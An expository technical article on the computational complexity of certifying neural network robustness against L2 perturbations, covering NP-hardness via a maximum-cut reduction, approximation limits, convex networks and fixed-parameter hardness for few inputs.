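# The complexity of verifying neural network robustness to L2 perturbations

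## The verification question for an L2 ball

A classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Networks that classify ordinary photographs well can still change their answer when the pixels are altered in ways a person would not notice. An input that is close to the original but gets a different answer is called an adversarial example. Robustness verification is the task of proving that no adversarial example exists near a given input.

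The L2, or Euclidean, distance between an original input x0 and a changed input x is ‖x − x0‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L2 ball of radius ε around x0 is the set of all inputs at distance at most ε from x0. A network is robust at x0 with radius ε if it gives the same answer for every input in the ball. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) gives this definition for a family of distances that includes L2. The definition applies to a single input and a network with fixed weights, so it does not depend on how the network was trained.

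### Robustness as a maximum

For each wrong class, meaning any class other than the network's answer at x0, the attack objective g(x) is the score of that class minus the score of the right one. It is negative at x0. An adversarial example for this class is a point of the ball where g is 0 or more (a tie counts as a failure), so the network is robust exactly when the maximum of g over the ball is below 0 for every wrong class. With ten classes, there are nine maximisation problems. Some papers solve the same problem with the sign flipped. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) minimise the right score minus the wrong one and call the result a robustness margin.

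Instead of fixing ε, one can ask how far away the nearest adversarial example is. This distance is the critical radius r\*, which Marro and Lombardi call decision boundary distance and *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls pointwise robustness. The two questions are nearly interchangeable, because knowing r\* settles the yes-or-no question for every ε, and one can approximate r\* by answering the yes-or-no question at each step of a binary search over ε.

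For a linear classifier the whole problem takes two lines. Each score is then a linear function of the input, so g is too: g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the wrong class's weight vector minus the right class's. Write x = x0 + v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε. Then g(x) = w·x0 + b + w·v, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality w·v is at most ‖w‖‖v‖, with equality when v points in the direction of w. Hence

max g = w·x0 + b + ε‖w‖, attained at x = x0 + εw/‖w‖.

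Setting this to zero gives r\* = |w·x0 + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x0 to the line or plane where the two scores tie. With several wrong classes, r\* is the smallest of these distances.

For example, with two inputs, w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x0 = (1, 0.5), we get g(x0) = 3 + 2 − 10 = −5 and ‖w‖ = 5, so r\* = 1. The classifier is robust at radius 0.5, where the maximum of g is −2.5, but not at radius 1.2, where the maximum is +1. The nearest adversarial example is x0 + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 1.3), where g is exactly 0.

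### One hidden layer

The formula stops working as soon as the network has a hidden layer. In a one-hidden-layer network, neuron i computes a linear function w_i·x + b_i of the input and passes the result through an activation function h. The scores are weighted sums of what comes out, and the difference of two weighted sums is again a weighted sum. So the problem becomes

maximise Σ c_i h(w_i·x + b_i) + d over all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε,

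where c_i is neuron i's weight in the wrong score minus its weight in the right one, and d is a constant. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, reduce the one-layer case to this form before proving that it is tractable for smooth activations and small balls.

A great deal depends on h:

- ReLU is h(t) = max(t, 0). It is zero for negative t and leaves positive t unchanged, so g consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks.
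- The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.
- A polynomial activation, such as h(t) = t², makes g itself a polynomial in the inputs.

Each of these is simple, but verification is difficult because a sum of many of them, with both positive and negative weights, can have many separate peaks.

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons illustrates the difficulty. Let x0 = 0 and g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) − 4. In one dimension, the ball is the interval from −ε to ε. As x moves away from 0, g rises at rate 2 to the right and rate 3 to the left, so its true maximum over the ball is 3ε − 4, at x = −ε. This maximum reaches zero at the critical radius, ε = 4/3.

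Exact verification means always answering "robust" below 4/3 and "not robust" from 4/3 upwards. Here that only requires checking both ends.

A certificate is a proof that g stays below 0, usually obtained by bounding its maximum from above. A crude bound treats the two neurons separately. Each ReLU outputs at most ε, so g is at most 5ε − 4. This bound is valid and proves robustness for every radius below 0.8. But treating the neurons separately allows x to be far to the right and far to the left at once, so the bound cannot prove robustness for radii between 0.8 and 4/3, even though the network is robust there. Dvijotham and colleagues describe their own bounds as sound but incomplete in this sense.

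An attack searches the ball for a point where g is at least 0, and finding one proves that the network is not robust at that radius. If the search starts slightly to the right of 0 and climbs, it ends at the right end of the interval, where g = 2ε − 4, so it succeeds only when ε is at least 2. For radii from 4/3 up to but below 2, it fails even though an adversarial example exists. A failed attack is therefore no evidence of robustness unless one can show that the search always finds the maximum of g over the ball.

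Practical tools often combine the two and give one of three answers. The algorithm in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown", and the first two answers are always correct. A tool that never returns "unknown" is usually called a "complete verifier".

### P, NP and coNP

Checking both ends took little computation. But a network with m ReLU neurons can have up to 2^m combinations of on and off neurons, if the input has enough dimensions to realise them all, and each combination can have its own linear formula for g. The complexity question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid enumerating them.

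The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Here the question consists of the weights, x0, and ε, written out in digits. For a linear classifier, the formula above shows that this question is in P. NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives Sudoku as an example, since a completed grid is easy to check however long it took to fill in.

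The question of whether the ball contains an adversarial example fits this pattern. The adversarial example itself is the proof, and a sceptic can check it by measuring its distance from x0, running the network on it once and comparing the scores.

A point with real coordinates might need infinitely many digits, which leaves a technical gap. Marro and Lombardi close it by assuming inputs of fixed precision, as in an image file. For ReLU networks, Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, instead uses a list of which neurons are on as the proof. Once that list is fixed, every condition on x is a linear inequality, and linear programming (a standard polynomial-time method for such systems) decides whether some x satisfies them all. Wurm notes that the argument fails for L2 because the ball adds a nonlinear condition. This failure seems repairable for ReLU networks. The point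 closest to x0 among those that satisfy the linear inequalities and g ≥ 0 solves a system of linear equations, so its coordinates are fractions of moderate length, and the checker only has to compare its squared distance with ε². The difficulty is more serious with tanh, because a computer cannot in general write down the scores exactly.

"Is the network robust at x0?" is the same question with yes and no exchanged. It belongs to coNP, the class where every "no" has a short proof. Nobody has found a way to give a short proof for every "yes". The obvious proof checks the on/off combinations one by one, and there can be exponentially many. A successful certificate is a short proof for that network, but a robust network is not guaranteed to have one.

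A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete, and its complement, which swaps the yes and no answers, is coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking ReLU classifiers of arbitrary depth is NP-complete for L2 and other distances, and hence that proving robustness is coNP-complete. If every robust network had a short proof of robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which few complexity theorists believe.

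All of this matters only if P and NP differ, which is still unproved. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

Hardness also concerns the worst case. Hardness proofs construct networks that encode a hard problem, and Marro and Lombardi state that they chose theirs without regard to how likely such networks are to arise naturally. Unless P = NP, an NP-hardness theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on every network. A polynomial-time algorithm could still be correct on every network of some restricted kind, or at every sufficiently small radius, and the theorem implies little about how hard it is to verify a typical trained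 classifier.

### The ball and the box

Most verification research uses the L∞ box instead, in which every coordinate may change independently by up to ε. In the linear example, the best attack over the box moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction increases g. The maximum of g is therefore g(x0) + ε(|w_1| + |w_2|) = −5 + 7ε, and the critical radius is 5/7, compared with 1 for the L2 ball. If we rotate the plane so that w becomes (5, 0), and rotate x0 with it, the L2 radius is still 1 because rotation preserves lengths. The L∞ radius rises from 5/7 to 1 because the box, unlike the ball, depends on the choice of coordinates.

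The box also has 2^n corners in n dimensions, which are useful for proving hardness. Each corner represents n binary choices, so the box gives the problem a combinatorial structure whatever the network computes. The ball has no corners, so in a one-hidden-layer network any binary choice must come from the neurons. This difference can determine whether a problem is tractable. For example, maximising a quadratic function is NP-hard over a box, but polynomial-time algorithms solve it over a ball.

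A hardness proof for the box therefore needs new work before it applies to the ball. Dvijotham and colleagues' proof for one hidden layer covers sigmoid activations (S-shaped, like tanh) only under L∞. Two later proofs cover L2, but both use extra layers. Wurm adds layers in front of a network to fold the L2 ball onto a smaller, flat-sided body inside it, so the original network receives only points from that body. Marro and Lombardi encode a logical formula, with x0 at (1/2, …, 1/2), and read each coordinate as true if it exceeds 1/2 and false otherwise. The corners of the box lie outside the ball of the same radius, so for L2 they use points nearer the centre that are still on the correct side of 1/2 in every coordinate. These points suffice because the network first rounds each coordinate to true or false, but it needs further layers to evaluate the formula. Neither construction fits in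 a single hidden layer. Proving L2 hardness there takes a separate argument that turns a graph problem called maximum cut into a network.

Practitioners prefer the L∞ box mostly for convenience, even if it is the harder shape for theory. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes L∞ neighbourhoods as a series of intervals, one for each input. Standard tools handle intervals well because they can be passed from layer to layer with simple arithmetic and give constraint solvers linear conditions. Fromherz and colleagues observed that the literature had concentrated on L∞ and that many of the tools that scale best did not support L2. Their explanation was that Euclidean distance requires non-linear optimisation and that interval methods are weak under it.

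One can always use L∞ tools by enclosing the L2 ball in a box, but the box also contains points outside the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball of radius ε lie at distance ε√n from the centre. Chiu and colleagues point out that this can effectively increase the attacker's radius by a factor of √n. For a 28 by 28 pixel grey image, n is 784 and the factor is 28.

Verifying robustness to L2 perturbations is useful partly because L2 distance is a common way to model imperceptible changes to an image. More recently, researchers have also wanted to verify robustness to changes in a network's internal representation of an image, which may alter the image's meaning rather than individual pixels. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, regard Euclidean distance as the natural measure for these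 changes. They also write that L2 verification which is both tight and scalable "remains a significant open challenge", even though bound-propagation methods are highly effective for L∞.

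## A ReLU network that encodes maximum cut

The L2 ball has no corners, so a hardness proof for one hidden layer must take its binary choices from the neurons. A ReLU neuron offers one such choice, since it is either off or on. Very simple networks are enough: no biases, only positive output weights, and x0 = 0. A positive output weight c can move inside its neuron, because c·max(0, t) = max(0, ct), so the network computes

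f(x) = Σ max(0, w_i·x).

For any number t, max(0, t) is the larger of 0·t and 1·t. Choosing 0 or 1 for every neuron amounts to choosing a subset S of the neurons. Write w_S for the sum of the weight vectors in S. Then f(x) is the largest value of w_S·x over all subsets S. To maximise f over the ball, we can fix S first and look for the best x afterwards. For a fixed S the function is linear, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for linear classifiers gives a maximum of ε‖w_S‖. Hence

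max f = ε · max ‖w_S‖, where the second maximum runs over all subsets S.

So verifying this network means finding the subset of the w_i with the longest sum. Taking all of them may be a poor choice, because they can cancel. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, derive the same formula for the network's Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of distance the input moves.

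### From a graph to a network

A graph is a set of vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Splitting the vertices into two groups cuts every edge whose ends fall in different groups. The maximum cut problem is to find the split that cuts the most edges, and deciding whether some split cuts at least k edges is NP-complete.

To turn a graph into a network, we give each edge an arbitrary direction. The network has one input per edge and one neuron per vertex. The weight vector w_v of vertex v has +1 at each edge that leaves v, −1 at each edge that enters v, and 0 elsewhere.

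Let w_S be the sum of the weight vectors of the vertices in a set S. An edge's coordinate in w_S is 0 if both ends lie in S, because +1 and −1 cancel, and also 0 if neither end does. If exactly one end lies in S, the coordinate is +1 or −1. The squared length of w_S is therefore the number of edges between S and the other vertices. If the maximum cut has C edges, the maximum of f over the ball is ε√C.

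Let f be the score of the wrong class and a positive constant T the score of the right one. Then g = f − T, which is −T at x0, and

r\* = T / √C.

Let ε = 1 and let T be a fraction with k − 1 < T² ≤ k (one with denominator 2k always exists). The network is then not robust at radius 1 exactly when C ≥ k, so an exact verifier can decide whether some split cuts at least k edges. Exact L2 verification is therefore NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, even when every hidden weight is −1, 0 or 1.

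The smallest interesting case is a triangle with vertices A, B and C and edges directed from A to B, B to C and C to A. The three weight vectors are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each has length √2, the sum of any two also has length √2, and all three sum to zero. This matches the graph, where every split cuts two edges or none, so the maximum cut is 2. With T = 1.5, r\* is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. One of the nearest adversarial examples is (0.75, 0, −0.75), where the first neuron outputs 1.5 and the other two output 0. There are six in all, spaced 60 degrees apart around x0. Each vertex added to a graph doubles the number of subsets to consider.

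The L∞ box allows a different encoding. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a network with one input per vertex and two neurons per edge that adds up |x_i − x_j| over all edges. When every input ranges from 0 to 1, the largest possible sum is the size of the maximum cut, reached at a corner of the box where the zeros and ones mark the two groups of vertices. This network and the previous one use the same table of +1s and −1s, with rows and columns exchanged.

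### How closely r\* can be approximated

A user may accept a certified radius somewhat below r\*. Suppose an algorithm always returns a radius r between ρr\* and r\*, for some fixed ρ below 1. On a graph network, T²/r² then lies between C and C/ρ², so the algorithm also estimates the maximum cut to within a factor ρ². A limit of α on approximating maximum cuts therefore implies a limit of √α on approximating r\*. The percentages for r\* below follow from this conversion and the formula for max f, since the original theorems are about cuts and matrix norms, not verification.

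The best known approximation of maximum cut is an algorithm that Goemans and Williamson published in 1995. It first relaxes the problem by assigning each vertex v a unit vector u_v, in a space of any dimension, instead of placing it in one of two groups. An edge between v and w contributes (1 − u_v·u_w)/2, which is 1 if the vectors are opposite and 0 if they are equal, so an ordinary split is the special case where all the vectors lie on one line. Allowing other vectors cannot lower the maximum, so the relaxed maximum U is at least C, and T/√U is a certified radius. U is the optimal value of a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

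Splitting the vertices by a random plane through the origin bounds how far U can exceed C. An edge whose vectors form an angle θ has its ends on opposite sides with probability θ/π, which is always at least 0.8786 times (1 − cos θ)/2. The random split therefore cuts at least 0.8786U edges on average, so C is at least 0.8786U and the certified radius is at least √0.8786, or about 94%, of r\*. On the triangle, the best vectors are 120 degrees apart and each edge contributes 3/4, so U = 2.25 and the certified radius is exactly 1, compared with r\* ≈ 1.06.

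Until recently it was unclear whether a better algorithm could exist. Håstad proved a hardness bound for maximum cut in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014), in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, state the bound as 16/17 (about 0.941), meaning that it is NP-hard to guarantee a larger fraction of the maximum cut. For r\* the limit is √(16/17), about 97%, which rules out only approximations within 3%. Khot, Kindler and colleagues, in *Optimal inapproximability results for MAX-CUT and other 2-variable CSPs?*, showed that 0.8786 is the true limit for maximum cut if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even to approximate poorly. As late as August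 2026, *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch*, an entry in an online list of open problems, recorded the gap between 0.8786 and 0.941 as open.

OpenAI closed it on 6 October 2026 by releasing a proof of the conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. It also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who says that OpenAI's release includes a proof of optimal NP-hardness for maximum cut that does not rely on the conjecture. The 3% figure is therefore out of date. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 94% of r\* on graph networks, and the Goemans–Williamson relaxation already guarantees that much.

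Other networks with positive output weights and no biases can be harder to approximate. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, the output f(x) is half of w_0·x + Σ|w_i·x|, where w_0 is the sum of all the w_i (zero in a graph network). Replacing x by −x changes the sign of the first term only, so the maximum of f over the ball is half the maximum of |w_0·x| + Σ|w_i·x|. As Briët and colleagues recount, Nesterov gave an algorithm in 1998 that achieves at least √(2/π) of the maximum of such a sum over an L2 ball. It uses the same kind of relaxation, with unit vectors in place of signs, and the squared maximum is at least 2/π of the relaxed value. The certified radius is then at least √(2/π), or about 80%, of r\*.

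Briët and colleagues proved that doing better is NP-hard, without relying on the Unique Games Conjecture. Their proof uses a small building block that takes an input vector x and outputs the average of |s·x| over all vectors s with entries +1 and −1. Among unit vectors, the output is largest when x has a single nonzero coordinate, where it equals 1. If x is spread thinly over many coordinates, s·x is close to normally distributed and the output is close to √(2/π), or about 0.8. Linking many blocks gives a labelling problem in which singling out a coordinate means choosing a label. The whole network's maximum output is 1 if a consistent labelling exists and stays near 0.8 otherwise, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.

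When the output weights have both signs, no such guarantee is possible. Let F be such a network without biases, and let g = F − 1. Scaling x by a positive factor scales F(x) by the same factor, so r\* is finite exactly when F is positive somewhere. Das and colleagues note that deciding whether F is positive somewhere is equivalent to a containment problem for zonotopes, the solids formed by all sums Σλ_i w_i with each λ_i between 0 and 1. Kulmburg and Althoff showed in 2021 that deciding containment is coNP-complete, so deciding whether F is ever positive is NP-hard. An algorithm that approximated r\* within any fixed factor would have to distinguish a finite radius from an infinite one. Adding one neuron with a tiny positive weight makes the radius finite in both cases, but the ratio between the two radii can still be arbitrarily large.

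### The opposite direction is easy

A network with positive output weights computes a convex function, so its value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Such networks are usually called input-convex, and Das and colleagues mention uses in optimal control and optimal transport. A convex function can have many separate peaks on a ball, but any local minimum is also a global minimum, and minimising the function takes polynomial time.

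Take the same two-class classifier, with scores f and T, but start from an input where f is above T. An attacker now has to lower f to T. To find the nearest point where f is at most T, introduce an extra variable y_i for each neuron and require

y_i ≥ 0, y_i ≥ w_i·x, and Σ y_i ≤ T.

These conditions are linear, so minimising ‖x − x0‖² under them is a convex quadratic program, which polynomial-time algorithms solve exactly. This also works for networks with biases. In the triangle network, f equals the largest input minus the smallest. At x0 = (2, 0, −2), f = 4, and the nearest point with f = 1.5 is again (0.75, 0, −0.75), at a distance of about 1.77.

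So exact verification of one classifier can be in P for the inputs it assigns to one class and NP-hard for those it assigns to the other. The inputs with f below T form a convex region with flat faces, each from a different subset S. For an input outside the region, a single projection finds the nearest point in it. For an input inside, r\* is the distance to the closest face, and the number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The triangle's region has six faces, one for each of its nearest adversarial examples.

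The easy direction requires the right score minus the wrong score to be convex. If each of ten classes has its own convex score, the difference between two scores generally contains neurons of both signs, so neither direction is easy.

### Why non-robustness is in NP

The maximum cut reduction shows that L2 verification is at least as hard as the problems in NP. For ReLU networks it is no harder, provided that every non-robust network has an adversarial example with short coordinates. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that Katz and colleagues' earlier proof that ReLU verification is in NP didn't bound the length of the coordinates. They supplied a bound for linear constraints by listing which neurons are on, as Wurm does.

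Given such a list, the remaining problem for the L2 ball is to find a nearest point. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses this structure in a practical verifier. The inputs that switch on a given set of neurons form a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat faces, on which the network is linear. The nearest adversarial example in that region is the projection of x0 onto the part where g is at least 0, which is also a polyhedron.

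This projection has short coordinates whenever the weights and x0 are fractions. Suppose Ax ≤ b describes the smaller polyhedron and x\* is its point nearest to x0. Some of the inequalities hold with equality at x\*. Take enough of these to determine the rest, and call them A′x = b′. At the nearest point, x\* − x0 must be a combination of the rows of A′, which leads to

x\* = x0 + A′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹(b′ − A′x0).

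Cramer's rule gives each coordinate of x\* as a ratio of determinants, so each is a fraction whose length is polynomial in the length of the input data. In the triangle network, r\* = 1.5/√2 is irrational, but the nearest adversarial example, (0.75, 0, −0.75), has rational coordinates, and a checker can compare its squared distance, 1.125, exactly with ε².

For ReLU networks with rational weights, non-robustness under L2 is therefore NP-complete, and robustness is coNP-complete. Non-robustness is in NP at any depth and is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Wurm had suggested that going beyond the L1 and L∞ distances means crossing a presumably large gap between NP and ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to solving polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Under L2, the problem remains in NP because the conditions for a nearest point are linear. Under L3, those conditions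 involve squares, and the nearest point can have irrational coordinates.

### Other distances and activations

The L2 result essentially predates neural network verification. Das and colleagues credit Bodlaender and colleagues (1990) with proving that maximising the p-norm over a zonotope is NP-hard for every whole number p ≥ 1. A norm is convex, so it attains its maximum at a corner of the zonotope, and every corner is a subset sum of the w_i. The case p = 2 is therefore the problem of finding the longest subset sum, which is the same as verifying f over an L2 ball.

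Under the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, the ball has only two corners per input dimension, and a convex function attains its maximum at one of them. One-hidden-layer networks with positive output weights are therefore easy to verify exactly. But Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates r\* under L1 within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. They reduce from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Their hard networks must therefore have negative output weights or more layers.

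Lim and colleagues cite this theorem as though it covered every Lp distance. The conclusion does hold for general ReLU networks under L2, but proving it takes a different argument, such as the one above for output weights of both signs. The conclusion fails for bias-free networks with positive output weights, where Nesterov's method certifies 80% of r\* regardless of the number of neurons. The table compares the three distances for these networks, with x0 = 0.

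| Distance | Finding r\* exactly | Largest fraction of r\* that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | polynomial time | all of it |
| L2 | NP-hard | about 80% |
| L∞ | NP-hard | between about 56% and 60% |

The last figure is the reciprocal of Grothendieck's constant, which Briët and colleagues place between about 1.68 and 1.78. The figure was also conditional on the Unique Games Conjecture until October 2026. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (2018) extends the hardness of approximation to every Lp distance between L2 and L∞.

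Dvijotham and colleagues prove L∞ hardness for sigmoid activations using Udell and Boyd's theorem that maximising a sum of S-shaped functions is NP-hard. Their proof leaves open whether the L2 problem is hard for smooth networks when the ball is not small.

One-hidden-layer tanh networks are also NP-hard to verify under L2, at least when their weights can grow with the size of the network. The proof replaces each ReLU in the graph network with a sum of tanh neurons. A steep tanh neuron, shifted and rescaled, is nearly a step from 0 to 1, and adding many small steps at evenly spaced positions gives a staircase that approximates a ReLU on any bounded interval. The maximum of f over the unit ball is √C, and for maximum cuts of k − 1 and k edges these values differ by more than 1/(2√k). A polynomial number of steps keeps the total error below a small fraction of this difference.

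### Noise on the weights

The hidden weights of the graph network are all −1, 0 or 1, and x0 lies on every neuron boundary at once. If hardness depended on this exact structure, slightly perturbing the weights might remove it. Something similar happens with the simplex method for linear programming, which can take exponential time on specially constructed problems. Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to the numbers in any linear program makes the simplex method's expected running time polynomial.

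Soltanalian proved that exact ReLU verification over a box has no such general guarantee. The proof starts with a logical formula of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables to hold. A one-hidden-layer network with four neurons per clause has a maximum of exactly (m − u)/3 over the unit box, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can violate. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from those where u is at least m/10. The maxima in the two cases differ by at least m/30, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

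The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), and affects every weight and bias. The number of parameters is proportional to m, so the combined effect of the noise is too, but it remains smaller than the margin. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). If an exact verifier ran in expected polynomial time on every network after such noise, randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in NP with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP.

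Soltanalian treats only the box, but the same comparison works for the graph network over an L2 ball. For some constants c > s, it is NP-hard to tell graphs with m edges and a maximum cut of at least cm from those with a maximum cut of at most sm. Over a ball of radius √m, the maximum of f is at least m√c in the first case and at most m√s in the second, so the gap is again proportional to m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, noise of standard deviation σ on the 2m nonzero hidden weights typically changes f by at most about 2σm anywhere in the ball. Noise on the biases and output weights adds terms of similar size. A small fixed σ therefore leaves most of the gap intact, however large the graph is.

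Both arguments apply noise only to existing connections. In the box construction each neuron has at most three inputs, and in the graph network each input feeds two neurons. If the noise also affected the zero weights, as it would in a fully connected network, its possible effect on the maximum would grow faster than m and could exceed the gap. The theorem also concerns the worst-case network before the noise is added, not typical trained networks. The maximum cut reduction does not cover networks with few inputs, because a graph network needs one input for every edge.

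## ReLU networks with few inputs

Some networks have very few inputs, such as controllers that read a handful of sensors. Let d be the number of inputs and n the number of hidden neurons. For any fixed d, exact verification takes polynomial time, but the exponent of n in the known algorithms' running times grows with d. Until 2026 it was unclear whether a better algorithm could keep that exponent fixed.

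Under L2, the relevant dimension is that of the space spanned by the weight vectors w_i. A change perpendicular to every w_i affects no neuron, and rotation leaves the L2 ball unchanged, so a network with 784 inputs whose weight vectors all lie in one plane is as easy to verify as a network with two inputs. Das and colleagues motivate the study of small d with the common assumption that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface. That assumption alone doesn't make d small, because the L2 ball around an image also extends away from the surface.

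### Counting linear regions

A bias-free network with one hidden layer and positive output weights can be written as f(x) = Σ max(0, w_i·x). The boundary of neuron i is the hyperplane w_i·x = 0, which passes through the origin, so the n boundaries cut the input space into cones. Within one cone the same set S of neurons is on, so f(x) = w_S·x, where w_S is the sum of the w_i over S. These cones are the network's linear regions.

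Each vertex of the network's zonotope, the set of all sums Σλ_i w_i with each λ_i between 0 and 1, corresponds to one linear region. For an input x inside a region, the point of the zonotope furthest in the direction x has λ_i = 1 if w_i·x is positive and λ_i = 0 if it is negative. This point is therefore the vertex w_S = Σ_{i∈S} w_i, where S is the set of neurons that are on at x. It stays the same while x remains in the region, and moves along an edge parallel to w_i to the next vertex when x crosses the boundary of neuron i.

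Das and colleagues illustrate this with the weight vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The zonotope is a hexagon with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1), and f has six linear regions. Three neurons have eight subsets, but two of these sum to (1, 1), which lies inside the hexagon, and no input switches on exactly the neurons in either subset. The vertex farthest from the origin is (2, 2), so the maximum of f over the unit ball is √8, or about 2.83.

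The longest subset sum is always a vertex, so a verifier can ignore all the other subsets. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes through the origin create at most

2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n − 1. For fixed d this grows like n^(d−1). A network with 100 neurons has up to

- 200 regions if d = 2,
- 9,902 regions if d = 3,
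- about 3.8 trillion regions if d = 10.

All of these are tiny compared with the 2^100 (about 10^30) subsets. With two inputs, a verifier can sort the boundaries by angle and go once around the circle, adding or removing one weight vector at each crossing. With ten inputs, a computer that checks a million regions per second would need about 44 days. Doubling the neurons to 200 would make this take about 600 times as long, or more than 70 years.

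If the neurons have biases, their boundaries need not meet at one point, and the number of regions grows like n^d. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that an algorithm can list these regions in time proportional to n^d. The verifier can then project x0 onto the part of each region where g is at least 0, as in the proof that non-robustness is in NP. The shortest distance from x0 to any of these projections is r\*. This method also works for output weights of both signs, so exact L2 verification of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks takes polynomial time for every fixed d. Ferlez and Shoukry proved a similar polynomial bound in 2020 for shallow networks and input sets with flat faces.

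### Fixed-parameter tractability

An algorithm that takes 2^d·n² steps also runs in polynomial time for every fixed d, but is far faster than enumeration. For d = 10 and n = 100, it takes about 10 million steps. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in at most F(d)·N^c steps, where N is the length of the problem written out, F is any computable function and the power c does not depend on d.

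Some questions about ReLU networks are fixed-parameter tractable in d. One example, which Froese and colleagues cite from earlier work, is whether a one-hidden-layer network ever maps two different inputs to the same output. An algorithm answers this in time (d+1)^d times a fixed power of n.

Theorists usually argue that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable by comparing it with the clique problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a graph with n vertices contains a clique of size k, meaning k vertices of which every two are joined by an edge. Trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps, and the known improvements still have an exponent proportional to k. A problem is W[1]-hard in d if a reduction translates clique into it with d bounded by a function of k alone. A fixed-parameter algorithm for such a problem would give one for clique. The assumption that clique has no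 such algorithm is written FPT ≠ W[1], and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares its role to that of P ≠ NP.

Whether L2 verification is fixed-parameter tractable for networks with positive output weights was an open problem at the learning theory conference COLT in 2025. Knauer, König and Werner (2013), in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*, had shown that finding the longest vector in a general polytope is W[1]-hard when the polytope is given by its faces. The question remained open because these networks define a special kind of polytope, a zonotope, and specify it by weight vectors rather than by its faces. In 2026 Das and colleagues proved that finding the longest vector is W[1]-hard for zonotopes too, and therefore that verifying these networks is W[1]-hard.

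### From cliques to networks

The reduction starts from multicoloured clique, where every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain exactly one vertex of each colour. The reduction builds a network that sums absolute values |a·x|. Each takes two ReLU neurons with positive output weights, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t).

The number of inputs may depend only on k, however many vertices each colour has, so many vertices must share a few inputs. Das and colleagues give each colour two inputs and represent each of its vertices by a different point on the unit circle. The a-th vertex gets the point (1 − a², 2a)/(1 + a²), which has rational coordinates. The first three points are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

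The network now needs a function that is largest, over the unit circle, exactly at these points and their opposites. The largest of |u·x| over all the chosen points u has this property, because it is 1 at each ±u and smaller elsewhere on the circle. This is a maximum, however, and the output of a one-hidden-layer network is a sum. Das and colleagues get around this by taking the polygon whose corners are the points ±u. Every polygon that is symmetric about the origin is a zonotope, so the maximum equals a sum of absolute values with one term for each pair of opposite edges. For the first two points,

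max(|x₁·0 + x₂|, |−0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂|) = 0.1·|3x₁ + x₂| + 0.3·|x₁ − 3x₂|.

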